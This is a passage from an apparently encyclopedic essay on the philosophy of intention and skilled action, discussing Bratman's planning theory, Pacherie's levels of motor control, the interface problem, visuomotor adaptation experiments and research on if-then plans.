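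Bermúdez also argues that skilled people must have an intention. He imagines playing football against his friend Lucho, who has just scored. He could chat with Lucho or punch him, stroke the dog running round the pitch, or lie down on the grass. All of these are affordances, and he has the skills to act on them. He thinks that if only the ball and the other players attract him, it is because he is keeping the goal of playing football active in his mind, and this directs his attention. Rietveld and Kiverstein themselves write that a door handle invites pulling "when we wish to enter a closed room", which seems to make the invitation depend on a goal.

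People with utilization behaviour, a condition often linked to frontal lobe damage, respond to affordances without such a goal. They may comb their hair with any comb they see, whoever owns it, or undress and go to bed in a house they are visiting. They use the objects competently and adjust to unexpected changes. Bermúdez therefore calls their behaviour skilful, but he regards it as a series of reactions rather than intentional action.

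Bermúdez is less convincing when he compares these patients with healthy people who react quickly. One of his examples is Bratman's case of the unexpectedly thrown ball. Another is the philosopher Wayne Wu's case of an expert fencer in a toy shop. Her niece lunges at her with a toy sword, and she automatically moves in a way that shows her training. Bermúdez sees no clear difference between these cases and the patients' behaviour, although he admits that a playful response might count as an action. But the fencer would presumably stay still if moving would knock over a small child, whereas the patients cannot adjust their responses to their other priorities. Pavese requires this kind of control for skill, and the fencer could have it without any particular intention in mind.

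Bermúdez also uses "intention" for any representation of a goal, even a pictorial or motor one. The football example supports (c) in that sense of the word, but in Bratman's stricter sense it supports (c) only if the player has settled on playing football, as people who turn up for a match usually have.

### Experts who think while performing

Some critics deny even that experts perform best without thinking. Barbara Montero, a philosopher and former ballet dancer, describes deliberating during a performance about how to respond to the music, and whispering "stretch-lift-whoosh" to herself to stay focused. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she finds that dancers on autopilot give performances "without spark". She points out that Knoblauch never said that thinking had caused his problem. She would not count the student golfers as experts, because she reserves that word for people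 who have practised thoughtfully almost every day for about ten years and still do.

In *Chess and the conscious mind*, Montero reports two small studies of chess players and argues that people deliberate consciously even when each player has only one minute for the whole game. This contradicts Dreyfus where his case seemed strongest. For *What is skilled coping?* (2014), Høffding interviewed the members of a professional string quartet and found that their states of mind while playing ranged from close reflection to something like a trance. Wayne Christensen, John Sutton and Doris McIlwain, working with Andrew Geeves, studied musicians and also found much more variety than Dreyfus's account suggests. They argue that experts leave the details of movement to automatic control and go on thinking about larger matters, such as strategy or an unusual situation. There is some evidence of this among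 pilots, since those with a great deal of experience analyse their situation more than those with less, which helps them respond quickly when problems arise.

Much of this evidence is self-report. Anyone who distrusts the batsmen's accounts of their eye movements should be just as cautious about the dancers' accounts of their thoughts and Larry Bird's account of his passes. But Montero and the others need only show that thinking is compatible with performing at the highest level. Professional rugby players, for instance, said that their most effective ways of coping with pressure included concentrating harder on the task. It is hard to believe that they are all mistaken and play well only when they fail to concentrate harder.

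### Deliberating and intending

Experts often act without deliberating, and they usually do better when they don't attend to the details of their movements. Dreyfus's description of the expert driver makes the first claim believable, and the studies of golfers directly support the second. Neither claim implies that experts act without an intention. If Bird passed the ball without noticing, he did not consciously intend that pass at that moment. But he was trying to win the game, and he would have counted it as his own failure if the ball had gone to an opponent. Dreyfus himself agrees with Searle that an action succeeds when it makes the world match "what we would want if we thought about it".

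Gehrman and Schwenkler try to distinguish an absorbed expert from someone on autopilot without mentioning intentions. On Monday, a driver pays attention to the road and drives smoothly to work. On Tuesday, tired and arguing with her spouse by text message, she grinds the gears, brakes hard at a red light and arrives at work, then remembers that she has an appointment across town every Tuesday. They say the difference lies in what she is absorbed in, and this explains why she grinds the gears. But the worst thing about Tuesday's drive is that she does not drive where she "set out to go", as they write. It is hard to explain what went wrong without saying that she intended to be somewhere else. She was not thinking about the appointment as she drove, so the intention must have been a standing one, and a description of her experience at the wheel could not have included it.

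The evidence suggests that the basketball player can plant her left foot without any intention about the foot, and that she would probably shoot worse if she tried to control it consciously. This adds to the case against (b), at least if the footwork is something she does and not just something her body does as she shoots. It gives no reason to deny that she intends to shoot. The strongest challenges to (c), the sudden catch and the fencer's parry, come from philosophers' examples and not from experiments on experts. Neither the catcher nor the fencer had any warning, so if they acted on an intention, they either formed it in a fraction of a second or already had it.

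## How an intention guides trained movement

If the player intends only to shoot, some other process must determine where her left foot lands and how far her hips turn. That process must depend in some way on her intention, because her foot usually lands in the right place for the shot. The philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie explains this dependence by dividing the control of an action into three levels.

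### Three levels of control

Pacherie (2008) drew on philosophers' work on intention and neuroscientists' work on movement to distinguish three levels of intention, and Mylopoulos and Pacherie (2019) updated the account in *Intentions*. They call the levels distal, proximal and motor intentions. The first two correspond roughly to future-directed and present-directed intentions.

The player's plan to shoot from distance early belongs to the first level. It concerns a kind of shot rather than a particular one, because before the game she doesn't know who will pass to her or where she will be standing. She formed it by reasoning, and it has to fit her other intentions and beliefs, so Mylopoulos and Pacherie hold that it must consist of concepts. When the ball arrives, she forms a second-level intention to shoot this ball now, from here, by combining her plan with what she sees and what she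 remembers about how she can move. Mylopoulos and Pacherie say that present-directed intentions often, but not always, inherit a plan in this way, which leaves room for acting on impulse.

Motor representations, the third level, depend on the person's goal as well as on the object in front of her. For example, people grasp the same cup differently depending on whether they mean to drink from it or turn it upside down. Motor representations also occur when someone watches or imagines an action, so Pacherie uses "motor intention" only for those that cause an action.

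In Bratman's theory, a future-directed intention gives way to a present-directed one when the time comes to act. Pacherie thinks all three levels keep controlling the action until it ends. If the opposing centre is injured and leaves the game, the player's plan should lead her to reconsider, since nobody is left to draw away from the basket. Her present-directed intention keeps her shot directed at the rim as the defender moves. Motor-level control is automatic and corrects the movement within fractions of a second.

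The third level also suggests an answer to the problem of deviant causation. According to Mylopoulos and Pacherie, many deviant cases arise because the intention does not work through a motor representation of the action. This seems true of the man who intended to tremble as a signal and then trembled from nerves, though deviance can also arise later in the causal chain.

Whether motor intentions are intentions matters to claim (b). Some motor representation surely directs the player's foot, so if motor intentions count, she intends to plant it, and (b) is true of almost every trained movement. Brozzo, in *Motor Intentions*, argues that some motor intentions do not meet the constraints on intentions. These constraints are that people can become conscious of their intentions, combine them with their beliefs, and keep them consistent with one another. Mylopoulos and Pacherie accept that motor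 intentions may not meet these constraints directly. They reply that higher levels of intention limit which motor intentions a person forms, and that she normally detects and corrects any mismatch, so motor intentions are consistent indirectly.

This reply explains why people's movements seldom conflict with their plans. It doesn't show that a person can plan around her motor representations, which is what Bratman requires of an intention. Brozzo thinks people have some intentions as detailed as motor representations. A player who can imagine how it feels to plant her foot might have such an intention, but nothing suggests that she needs one whenever she shoots.

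### What a motor representation is about

In *Intention and Motor Representation in Purposive Action*, Butterfill and Sinigaglia (2014) also separate motor representations from intentions, though for a different reason. They begin with a similarity between the two. Motor representations, like intentions, can represent outcomes, not just joint angles and muscle contractions. Researchers test this by varying the movement while keeping the outcome the same, or the reverse. For example, a person closes her hand to grasp an object with ordinary pliers but opens it with reverse pliers. Some activity in the movement system accompanies grasping in both cases. Other activity differs depending on whether someone grasps an object to eat it or to put it down, even though the grasping movement is the same.

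Representing outcomes makes movement easier to plan. A hand alone can move in more than twenty independent ways, and the best grip on a heavy frying pan depends on whether the cook is about to carry it or empty it. Nobody could work all this out by explicit reasoning in the time available.

Intentions and motor representations differ in their format. A line on a map and a list of written directions can represent the same route, but some tasks, such as counting river crossings, are easier with the map. Butterfill and Sinigaglia think that motor representations have their own format, and they find evidence for this in how people imagine acting. Imagining moving an object takes about as long as moving it would, and imagining grasping a cup takes more effort when the handle points the wrong way.

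An experiment with pictures supports this. Most people are less accurate at judging whether a picture shows a left or a right hand when the hand is rotated into a position that would be awkward to adopt, but they have no such difficulty with rotated letters. People with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that impairs motor representation, can do both tasks but do not show this difference. Since both groups saw the same pictures, Butterfill and Sinigaglia conclude that most people solve the hand task using representations in a motor format.

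Intentions seem to have the format of sentences. Someone can intend to cross seven different bridges in 48 hours without choosing which bridges, and no motor representation could leave the bridges unspecified. Likewise, a person who has only read about basketball can intend to learn the jump shot, but she cannot imagine taking one the way a former player can.

### The interface problem

If intentions and motor representations differ in format, it is puzzling that they so often agree. Butterfill and Sinigaglia ask you to imagine that you are strapped to a spinning wheel that is about to plunge you into freezing water, with a lever on your right and a button on your left. You decide that the lever gives you the better chance, so you reach for it, grasp it and pull. Your intention and the motor representations that guided your arm were both about the lever. This match was not an accident, and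 Butterfill and Sinigaglia call the problem of explaining it the interface problem.

An intention and a motor representation can match even if they represent different outcomes. Butterfill and Sinigaglia say that two outcomes match if one would normally cause the other or be part of it. So a motor representation of planting the left foot matches an intention to shoot, although the intention isn't about feet.

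Butterfill and Sinigaglia reject two obvious explanations of how intentions and motor representations come to match. The first is that seeing the lever produces both. But people often intend things that nothing around them prompts, and what they see does not simply trigger their motor representations either. The second is that intentions cause motor representations with matching contents. This would require translating from one format into the other, and they object that nobody knows how such a translation works or even how to investigate it. Logan and Crump's typists typed whole words easily but struggled to pick out one hand's letters, which suggests that the intention to be translated would contain little of the movement.

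### Four proposed answers

Butterfill and Sinigaglia try to avoid relying on translation. The instruction "Follow this route!" next to a marked map does not describe a single turn, because the map shows them. They propose that an intention can defer to a motor representation in the same way. A surgeon might imagine several ways of gripping a delicate structure with tweezers until she finds a good one and thinks "Do that!" The motor representation she used in imagining the grip determines what "that" refers to. She needs such an experience to acquire the concept, but can then use it without imagining anything.

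Shepherd (2017), in *Skilled Action and the Double Life of Intention*, endorses an objection that Mylopoulos and Pacherie made to this proposal. To defer to the right motor representation, a person must already be able to tell which one is right, and this seems to require the translation that the proposal was meant to avoid. Shepherd adds that Butterfill and Sinigaglia treat pointing as inessential to deferring, yet explain deferring only through an example of pointing. The surgeon has just tried out the grip and chosen it, which partly explains how she can tell which representation is right. The person on the wheel has rehearsed nothing. If he relies on a concept of pulling that he acquired years ago, we still need to know how that concept leads to the right motor representation for this lever.

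Mylopoulos and Pacherie's own answer, as Shepherd explains it, relies on executable action concepts, which are concepts of actions a person can perform. I have a concept of wagging a tail, but I can't execute it. An executable concept requires a motor schema, which stores the general form of an action and leaves the details open. The player's schema for a jump shot would contain what her shots have in common, and she would fill in the distance and the height of release each time. This makes good sense of practice, because someone who learns a new movement also gains a new action she can intend.

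Shepherd objects that the problem reappears between the concept and the schema. People use the concept in reasoning, whereas the schema is presumably in a motor format, so the connection between them still needs explaining. Filling in the details also requires information in a form the movement system can use. Mylopoulos and Pacherie say attention selects this information, but Shepherd thinks this redescribes the step without explaining it.

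Shepherd himself thinks that intentions can have contents in both formats. A former player who imagines a shot is using both, and the player on court may be too. One part of her intention lets her reason that an early shot will draw the centre out, and another specifies the shot in terms that the movement system can use directly. He does not think every intention has both, since intentions about next week rarely need motor contents. Repetition may also tie the thought of grasping one's own coffee mug so closely to a schema that the thought is enough without motor contents.

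One objection to this view is that people are not conscious of their motor representations and so cannot reason with them. Shepherd replies that people may be able to notice these representations even though they often don't, and that they seem to draw on them when they imagine moving. A second objection is that he has only moved the interface problem inside the intention, where the two kinds of content still have to fit together. He answers that people face this problem whenever they think. They describe what they see and reason about maps, so they must have learned to combine formats somehow. His answer makes translation between formats less mysterious but still implies that people need it.

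Ellen Fridland gives a fourth answer, which Mylopoulos and Pacherie (2021) summarise in *Skilled Action Control*. She distinguishes general intentions, which specify an end such as hitting the bullseye, from practical intentions, which specify the means, such as throwing the dart. The movement system then determines how to carry out the nearest practical intention. Separate control structures, rather than either kind of intention, adjust the details of a movement while it is under way. The advantage of this division is that we need not explain differences in skill by differences in intention. For example, sprinters all intend to start at the gun, but some are better at it than others.

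Fridland's distinction identifies where an intention meets the movement system, but it does not explain how "throw the dart" becomes a movement of the arm. Wayne Christensen doubts that there is a single meeting point. He proposes several layers of control that share representations in different formats and plan the action together. It is hard to choose between these views by reflecting on examples, partly because people's movements normally match their intentions.

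### Turning the cursor away from the hand

Researchers who study how people learn movements have found a way to separate the intention from the trained movement. A participant who cannot see her hand moves a cursor to a target on a screen, while a computer rotates the cursor's path away from the direction her hand moves.

Mazzoni and Krakauer, in *An Implicit Plan Overrides an Explicit Strategy during Visuomotor Adaptation* (2006), used a ring of eight targets spaced 45 degrees apart. Participants moved a cursor by turning their wrist. After some normal trials, the computer rotated the cursor's movement 45 degrees anticlockwise, and participants missed twice by about 45 degrees. The experimenters then explained the rotation and told them to counter it by aiming at the next target clockwise.

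The participants hit the proper target straight away, but over about 80 trials the cursor drifted steadily towards the neighbouring target they were aiming at. When the experimenters told them to drop the strategy and aim straight at the proper target, they missed by 19 degrees on average instead of the full 45. They had therefore partly adapted to the rotation while using a strategy that made adapting unnecessary. Their growing errors frustrated them, and none of them understood the cause. Over the first 24 movements, they adapted at about the same rate as a second group who had no strategy, so the strategy did not slow adaptation at first.

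### A 45-degree trial

Taylor and Ivry (2011), in *Flexible Cognitive Strategies during Motor Learning*, explain the drift by distinguishing two errors. The target error is the distance between the cursor and the target. The aiming error is the distance between the cursor and where the person aimed.

Directions here are measured in degrees clockwise from the target. On her first trial with the strategy, a participant aims at 45 and her hand goes to 45. The computer subtracts 45, so the cursor appears at 0, on the target. She has succeeded, and her target error is 0, but the cursor is 45 degrees from where she aimed, so her aiming error is 45 degrees. Her movement system adjusts her next reach as if her hand had not gone far enough clockwise.

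Suppose that it corrects 2 per cent of the aiming error each time, a rate that Taylor and Ivry used in simulations. On the second trial she again aims at 45, but her hand goes to 45.9 and the cursor misses by 0.9 degrees. By the twenty-first trial her hand is going to about 60, and she misses by about 15 degrees. In general, if *s* is where she aims and *x* is the adjustment so far, then

cursor = *s* + *x* − 45

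target error = *s* + *x* − 45

aiming error = *s* − cursor = 45 − *x*

Her aim, *s*, does not appear in the last line, so the aiming error is the same wherever she aims. Choosing her aim well therefore does not stop the adjustment. If she kept aiming at 45, the drift would continue until *x* reached 45 and the cursor landed on the neighbouring target.

None of Taylor and Ivry's thirty participants drifted that far. Each made 320 reaches with the rotation on, about four times as many as in the earlier experiment. For ten participants, the landmarks they could aim at stayed on the screen. Their drift peaked at 14.8 degrees after roughly 64 reaches, and by the end they were hitting the target again. For another ten, the landmarks vanished as soon as the hand moved, and the drift peaked at 10 degrees. The last ten saw no landmarks during these trials and drifted by only 3.2 degrees. Taylor and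 Ivry infer that a visible landmark gives the movement system a definite place to compare the cursor with, so aiming at a precise point makes the drift worse.

They suggest that performance recovers because people change their aim when the target error grows too large. If the adjustment has reached 15 degrees, for example, aiming at 30 degrees will put the cursor on the target. Some participants said afterwards that they had done something like this, by aiming between the landmark and the target. Mazzoni and Krakauer had concluded that the movement system overrides a conscious strategy, but with more trials people can consciously compensate for the system's adjustment.

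### Learning centres on the aim

In *Visuomotor Learning Generalizes Around the Intended Movement*, Day, Roemmich and colleagues (2016) tested where in space this unnoticed learning is strongest. Seventy people reached for a target straight ahead while the computer rotated the cursor by 45 degrees, again for 320 trials. Before each reach, they named the numbered landmark they were aiming at. By the end, they moved their hands about 45 degrees to one side of the target to correct for the rotation, but they reported aiming only about 25 degrees to the side. The remaining 20 degrees or so came from learning they had not noticed.

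Every 40 trials, Day and colleagues removed the landmarks and the feedback and asked people to reach straight at a target, which measured their unnoticed learning directly. Different groups made these test reaches in different directions. The researchers compared the results with the amount of unnoticed learning they had calculated by subtracting people's reported aim from the direction of their hand.

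| Direction of the test reach | What had happened there | Learning measured, as a share of the amount calculated |
|---|---|---|
| 30° towards the aim | People had aimed near here | 97% |
| 45° towards the aim | Their hands had gone here | 66% |
| 0° | The target was here | 64% |
| 30° the other way | The cursor had sometimes landed here | 49% |
| 60° towards the aim | No aims or reaches | 27% |
| 90° the other way | No aims or reaches | 50% |

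The learning was strongest in the direction people had aimed, even though their hands had gone elsewhere hundreds of times. Within individuals, too, unnoticed learning was greatest in the direction they had most often reported aiming.

Shepherd takes this as support for his view. The conscious aim determines what the movement system predicts, so he thinks the intention must specify the aim in a format the system can use. The experiment shows that the content of an intention reaches the movement system. But the result would presumably have been the same if the intention deferred to a motor representation, or if something translated the intention, so it doesn't favour his answer over the others. It does weaken Butterfill and Sinigaglia's complaint that nobody knows how to investigate the transfer.

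Shepherd also argues that people in these experiments cannot be deferring to their motor representations, because they use what they know to override them. But someone who decides to aim at 30 instead of 45 is overriding the results of her recent learning, and she may still rely on a motor representation of reaching to 30.

Researchers disagree about how separate the two processes are. Some have held that unnoticed learning does not depend on whether the person hits the target, but *Competition between parallel sensorimotor learning systems* argues that target errors drive both kinds of learning. Unnoticed learning seems insufficient for the whole task. Wilterson and Taylor (2021), in *Implicit Visuomotor Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training*, found that it levelled off even when people trained for five days in a row.

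In *Implicit sensorimotor adaptation comprises distinct mechanisms for action selection and execution*, Wang, Lam and colleagues (2026) report a second kind of unnoticed learning. They showed the cursor a second and a half after each reach, a delay that almost eliminates the adjustment described above, and increased the rotation by only half a degree per trial. When people were later told to reach straight for the target, their hands still went 10 to 14 degrees to one side. The effect was larger in people who had heard beforehand that repeated movements tend to become biased, and smaller in people who had heard about the rotation in detail. Wang and colleagues conclude that people partly mistake the rotation for a bias in their own movements and correct for it without realising.

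If so, unnoticed processes help to select a movement as well as carry it out. This is a problem for any account that has the person choose the action and automatic processes only execute it, as Fridland's does and Stanley and Krakauer's account of skill tends to. Since this second process depends on what people have been told, it is not isolated from their beliefs the way motor representations are supposed to be.

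### Movements that the intention leaves out

The participants in Day and colleagues' experiment intended to reach about 25 degrees to one side, and their hands went 45 degrees. Their intention shaped the movement without matching it, because their learning had formed around their aim. The player's intention to shoot could shape her footwork in a similar way, even though it isn't about her foot. She has planted that foot thousands of times in practice while intending to shoot, and the movement system may have adjusted the step to serve that aim.

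This gives some support to (c). If intentions made no difference once a movement had become automatic, we would expect unnoticed learning to centre on what the hand did or on what the person saw. But these participants had practised for a single session and had to say where they were aiming before every reach, so the experiment cannot show that someone with ten years of training needs an intention each time she acts.

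It is weaker evidence against (b). A participant does not intend to move her hand at 45 degrees, but a defender of (b) can say that "moving her hand at 45 degrees" is another description of a reach she does intend, as "sawing Smith's plank" is another description of sawing the plank. The player's foot is a better test because planting it is a separate part of the shot.

The movement system worked against the participants' intentions only because they were aiming at one place to hit another. When someone aims at the target itself, *s* is 0 and the target error and the aiming error are the same size, so any adjustment that reduces one also reduces the other. The player usually aims at the basket she wants to hit, so what she intends and what the movement system corrects for seldom differ, and she has little reason to notice that there are two processes.

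## Plans as intentions

The catcher and the fencer had no time to plan, but the basketball player decided before the game to shoot from distance early. We could describe her state of mind without mentioning intention, as a desire to draw the opposing centre out and a belief that long shots will do it. Bratman thinks this leaves out her commitment to shooting from distance. "We are planning creatures," he writes. He begins with the intentions people hold in advance and asks what they use them for. If he is right that her plan is itself an intention, she already has that intention when the ball arrives.

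### Why people settle matters in advance

Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, gives two reasons why people make some decisions before the moment of acting. Deliberating takes time, and someone who is about to act often has little of it. A player who waited for the ball before working out how to draw a centre away from the basket would probably lose the ball. People also have to coordinate what they do now with what they will do later and with what others do. The player's team-mates can leave space for her near the three-point line because they can count on her to go there.

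Desires are not enough for this. As long as the player merely wants to open with long shots and also wants to open by passing, neither she nor her team-mates can build on either. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, Bratman (1987) treats intentions as elements of larger plans, which are usually incomplete. Most of the roles he gives them reappear in *Rational Planning Agency* (2017). Someone who intends to do A normally:

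1. treats the question of whether to do A as settled;
2. rules out options that she believes are incompatible with doing A;
3. works out how to do A, as far as she needs to;
4. does not reopen the question without some reason to;
5. does A, or at least sets about it, when she sees that the time has come.

The player's plan passes all five tests. She has stopped wondering how to open the game, and she turns down a set play that would put her under the basket. She asks the point guard to look for her early, she doesn't change her mind after one miss, and she shoots when the ball comes. The gamer's attitude to target 1 fails the second test because he doesn't let it rule out going for target 2.

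### A trip home

In Bratman's own example, he is away for the weekend and intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. At first that is nearly the whole plan, and he still has to work out how to get from his hotel to the airport. He rules out the afternoon airport limousine without weighing its merits, because he has arranged to meet an old friend then. That leaves a cab or a bus after the meeting, and he weighs speed and convenience against price only when choosing between these two. Suppose he decides on a cab at six. When he sees that it is six, he will look for a cab without reconsidering whether to go home. Meanwhile, his wife can plan to meet him when he lands.

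His plans are nested. He plans to take the cab as part of getting to the airport, and he plans to get to the airport as part of flying home. If no cab comes, he can switch to the bus without reconsidering the flight. But if the airline cancels the flight, he no longer has a reason to take the cab.

Someone to whom a cab and a bus seem equally good can still choose one. Bratman uses choices like this against Davidson, who came to identify an intention with an unconditional judgement that an action is desirable. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the objection, if intending to take the cab were judging it better than the bus, this person could not intend to take either. If it were only judging the cab to be no worse, they would intend to take both. Deciding what to do is therefore different from judging how good the options are.

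The plan is also partial, and some of it is never filled in. He never decides, for example, which foot to put into the cab first. Bratman requires people to fill in their plans only as far as they believe they now need to, so this omission is allowed. Likewise, the player would have to include planting her left foot in her plan only if she believed that she could not shoot without intending to plant it, and after years of practice she has no reason to believe that.

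### Three demands on plans

Bratman thinks that rational people's plans meet three demands. The plans are consistent with one another and with the person's beliefs, which is the demand that caused trouble for the gamer. They are also means-end coherent, so the person settles on means in time to use them. If cabs had to be booked a day ahead, for example, Bratman would be irrational to reach Sunday morning still intending to take one but with no intention of booking it. Finally, the plans are stable, because people couldn't coordinate anything around plans they kept reconsidering.

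Stability is the hardest of these to define, since people sometimes should change their minds. Bratman imagines that he has decided to go to the theatre instead of a piano concert. If he learns that he can't get in, he has to reconsider, because he cannot rationally intend what he believes he cannot do. If he learns that the play is even better than he thought, he has no need to. Other cases are less clear, such as finding that the tickets cost more than he expected, or that he could hear a string quartet instead. Davidson compared an intention to "an interim report", which suggests that Bratman should reconsider whenever his information changes. Bratman replies that reconsidering has its own disadvantages. He may have booked a table near the theatre and told a friend where to find him, and he would have to rearrange both. If he would enjoy the quartet only slightly more, the gain may not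 be worth the trouble. It can then be reasonable for him to see the play, even though he would reasonably have chosen the quartet if he had started from scratch.

People can't work out every time whether to reconsider a plan, because working that out also takes time. They mostly rely on habits that make them reconsider in some circumstances and not in others. Bratman calls such a habit reasonable if it does enough, over the long run, to help the person get what she rationally wants. If she sticks to a plan because of a reasonable habit, he counts her as reasonable on that occasion too, even if reconsidering would have turned out better.

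This justification has the same structure as rule-utilitarianism, the view that people should follow generally beneficial rules even when breaking one would do more good. It faces a similar dilemma, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. If the reasons for being someone who sticks to plans are also reasons to stick to each plan, then a person who foolishly decides to do something gains a reason to do it, and that reason might even be decisive. If they are not, Bratman seems to be recommending a habit that is useful overall but sometimes makes people act irrationally.

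Bratman now accepts that the practical benefits do not fully explain why the demands apply in each case. He adds that the demands reflect what a planning agent needs to govern herself, both at a given moment and over time. He has also adopted John Broome's suggestion that the irrationality lies in a combination of attitudes. Someone is irrational if she intends an end and believes that she must intend a certain means to it, but doesn't intend the means. She can resolve this by giving up the end, so having a foolish plan doesn't give her a reason to carry it out.

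Some philosophers, including Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny, doubt that there are any such demands. Kolodny suggests that caring about consistency for its own sake would be caring about "psychic tidiness". On this sort of view, someone who plans to be in two places at once makes a mistake only because she has reason not to do one of the things she plans. If this is right, Bratman's argument from the video game has a false premise. But the sceptics can agree that people's plans usually play the five roles, and those roles are enough to decide whether someone has a plan.

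### Plans that wait for a cue

The player can plan to shoot early, but she can't plan to shoot at 7.42, since she doesn't know when the ball will reach her. She has to plan for an occasion rather than an exact time. If she also says, "If their centre goes off injured, I'll drive to the basket instead," she might be predicting that she will form an intention to drive, or she might already have an intention with the injury as part of its content. Ferrero (2009), in *Conditional Intentions*, calls these the external and internal readings, and counts only the internal one as a conditional intention. The difference is important for skilled action because on the external reading she has to form a new intention when the centre leaves the court, while on the internal reading she only has to notice that he has left.

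Ferrero also separates conditions that make an act possible from conditions that restrict what the person intends. In Mozart's *Don Giovanni*, Donna Elvira vows to tear out her faithless lover's heart if she finds him and he does not return to her. She has to find him to kill him. She could still kill him if he returned to her, but she doesn't intend to in that case. Similarly, the player needs the ball to shoot, whereas an injury to the centre would restrict when she drives.

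Ferrero argues that a person carries out a conditional intention only if the condition holds and she acts. His main argument is that carrying out an intention is an achievement. Suppose a nurse intends to change a patient's dressing tomorrow if he is still alive. If he dies overnight, she has achieved nothing, and her intention no longer guides what she does. Ferrero calls the intention moot. If the condition's failure were enough to carry out the intention, she could also do so by killing the patient tonight. Ferrero doesn't think this example is decisive, because her professional duties may explain what is wrong with that.

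Until then, she really has the intention and already has to take it into account. Masetto, another character in the opera, intends to beat Don Giovanni if he tries to seduce Masetto's fiancée. Masetto hopes the occasion never arises and may try to prevent it, but he has to stay ready. His intention therefore restricts his other plans, and he has to think about how to carry it out before the condition is met. Ferrero argues that most intentions are conditional in this way, even if people don't say so. For example, the player who intends to shoot early doesn't intend to do it if a team-mate is lying hurt under the basket.

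### If-then plans

The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer has studied simple conditional plans since the early 1990s. Bieleke, Keller and Gollwitzer (2021), in *If-then planning*, contrast a "goal intention", such as wanting to eat more fruit, with an "implementation intention", such as "if I am looking for a snack, then I will eat an apple first". They think forming an implementation intention makes the situation in the plan easier to notice and links it to the planned response, so that noticing the situation starts the response automatically.

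*Promoting the translation of intentions into action by implementation intentions* (Wieber, Thürmer and Gollwitzer, 2015) describes an experiment in which all the participants intended to collect a food coupon on the way to the cafeteria. Of those who had also planned when, where and how they would do it, 80 per cent collected the coupon, compared with 50 per cent of the others. The planners were also quicker to recognise words describing the place, and this difference statistically accounted for their higher collection rate. In another study, people withdrawing from opiates had until the end of the day to write a CV. Of those who planned when and where to write it, 80 per cent finished, compared with none of those who planned when and where to eat lunch instead.

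Most effects are smaller than these. Melum and Martiny-Huenger (2026) cover 642 tests in *A systematic review and meta-analysis on the effectiveness of if-then plans*, the largest meta-analysis so far. In the 373 tests they classed as using true if-then plans, the average effect was 0.43 standard deviations, so the average person with a plan did better than about 67 per cent of people without one. They caution that these tests come disproportionately from laboratory studies in which researchers gave people a plan, because published reports seldom include the plans people write for themselves.

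In their own meta-analysis of 12 comparisons, people trying to eat more fruit and vegetables reported eating about 0.3 of a portion more per day if they had if-then plans. An earlier estimate for healthy eating fell from 0.26 to 0.12 standard deviations after its authors corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children* (Breitwieser and Reinelt, 2026) reports an average effect of 0.31 across 52 results. So if-then plans seem to help people do what they intend, but the benefit in everyday life may be small.

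### Starting without a fresh decision

How these plans work matters more to the question about skill than how much they help. Wieber and colleagues report that people with if-then plans responded faster to the cue even while busy with another task, and did no worse at that task. In another experiment, people watched a video of someone making xenophobic remarks and chose points at which to object. Those who had made an if-then plan to object did so sooner.

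The most direct evidence comes from cues that people don't consciously see. Bayer, Achtziger and colleagues (2009), in *Responding to Subliminal Cues*, flashed a cue too briefly for people to notice. Those who had made an if-then plan were still quicker to start the planned response. They can't have consciously decided to respond to a cue they didn't know was there. This supports the earlier suggestion that people in reaction-time experiments form one conditional intention at the start and then let the signal trigger each press. However, the plan only sped up a response rather than producing a whole action, and the experiment can't rule out an unconscious intention formed on the spot.

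When people have to remember to do something in the middle of another task, an if-then plan makes them more likely to remember but slows them slightly at the other task. Wieber and colleagues take this as a sign that the plan involves controlled processes as well as automatic ones.

People can also abandon these plans. Bieleke and colleagues describe experiments by Legrand in which students had to pick a matching card as quickly as possible. One correct card always appeared early, but picking it had an unpleasant consequence. When the consequence was having to press the space bar repeatedly, students with only a goal picked that card less often over time (from 73 to 63 per cent), while those with an if-then plan kept picking it (from 74 to 77 per cent). When picking it cost them money, the rate among students with a plan fell from 72 to 31 per cent. This is roughly what Bratman would expect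 of an intention, since the students with a plan resisted small pressures to reconsider but gave way to a large one.

If-then plans seem to differ from habits, although some psychologists have called them "instant habits". van Timmeren and de Wit (2022), in *Instant habits versus flexible tenacity*, tested this with a game in which different vans delivered different ice creams, only some of which were worth points. Participants rehearsed either plans about vans ("If I see this van, then I will press") or intentions about ice creams. The plans about vans helped at first. But when the values of the ice creams changed, people did worse with the vans they had made if-then plans for. In the second experiment, this was true even of vans for which the correct response hadn't changed, whereas a habit would have hurt them mainly where it had. They couldn't adjust their plans well, apparently because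 they had learned less about which van delivered which ice cream. Their median score for this knowledge was 57 per cent, compared with 93 per cent when they had focused on the ice creams.

Martiny-Huenger, Martiny and colleagues (2017), in *From conscious thought to automatic action*, found that people who had planned to point at something were afterwards quicker to extend their elbow when they saw it. The effect changed when "grab" replaced "point at" in the plan. So whatever the explanation turns out to be, a plan formed in words can prepare a particular movement. This bears on how intentions and motor representations come to match.

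These experiments make it plausible that the player could shoot because of a plan she made in the dressing room, without deciding again when the ball arrives. They don't show that skilled players usually do this. The planned responses were mostly simple, such as pressing a key, and the experimenters had told people to make the plans.

### Whether every intentional action involves a plan

If intentions are plans, it is not obvious why every intentional action should involve one. Pacherie's *Two teleological creation myths* sets out David Velleman's version of this objection. Bratman explains that people have intentions because intentions let them deliberate in advance and coordinate. But someone who spontaneously waves to a friend hasn't deliberated and has nothing further to plan or coordinate. An intention to wave would give her neither benefit, so Bratman's theory offers no reason to think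 she has one.

Velleman adds that even planning ahead can be pointless. A voter may have good reason to start thinking early about whom to vote for, but no reason to decide before she reaches the booth, since marking the ballot takes no preparation. This example is weaker, because deciding early would let her stop thinking about the choice, and saving effort is one of the benefits Bratman describes.

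Kieran Setiya, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention, takes the objection further. Anyone who does something for a reason does it intentionally. The woman waves because she is glad to see her friend, and that answers Anscombe's question "Why?" Setiya asks why her reason should have to work through a plan. Bratman's conditions for acting intentionally include an intention, but they don't explain why one is necessary.

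One reply is that any action that takes time needs guidance. In *Control*, Pacherie argues that Bratman treats present-directed intentions as little more than "transmission belts" for earlier ones and overlooks their role in guiding and monitoring action. On this view, the intention to wave has a purpose, because it guides the wave. But if guiding a movement were enough to make a state an intention, the other four tests would no longer matter, and the gamer would intend to hit both targets after all.

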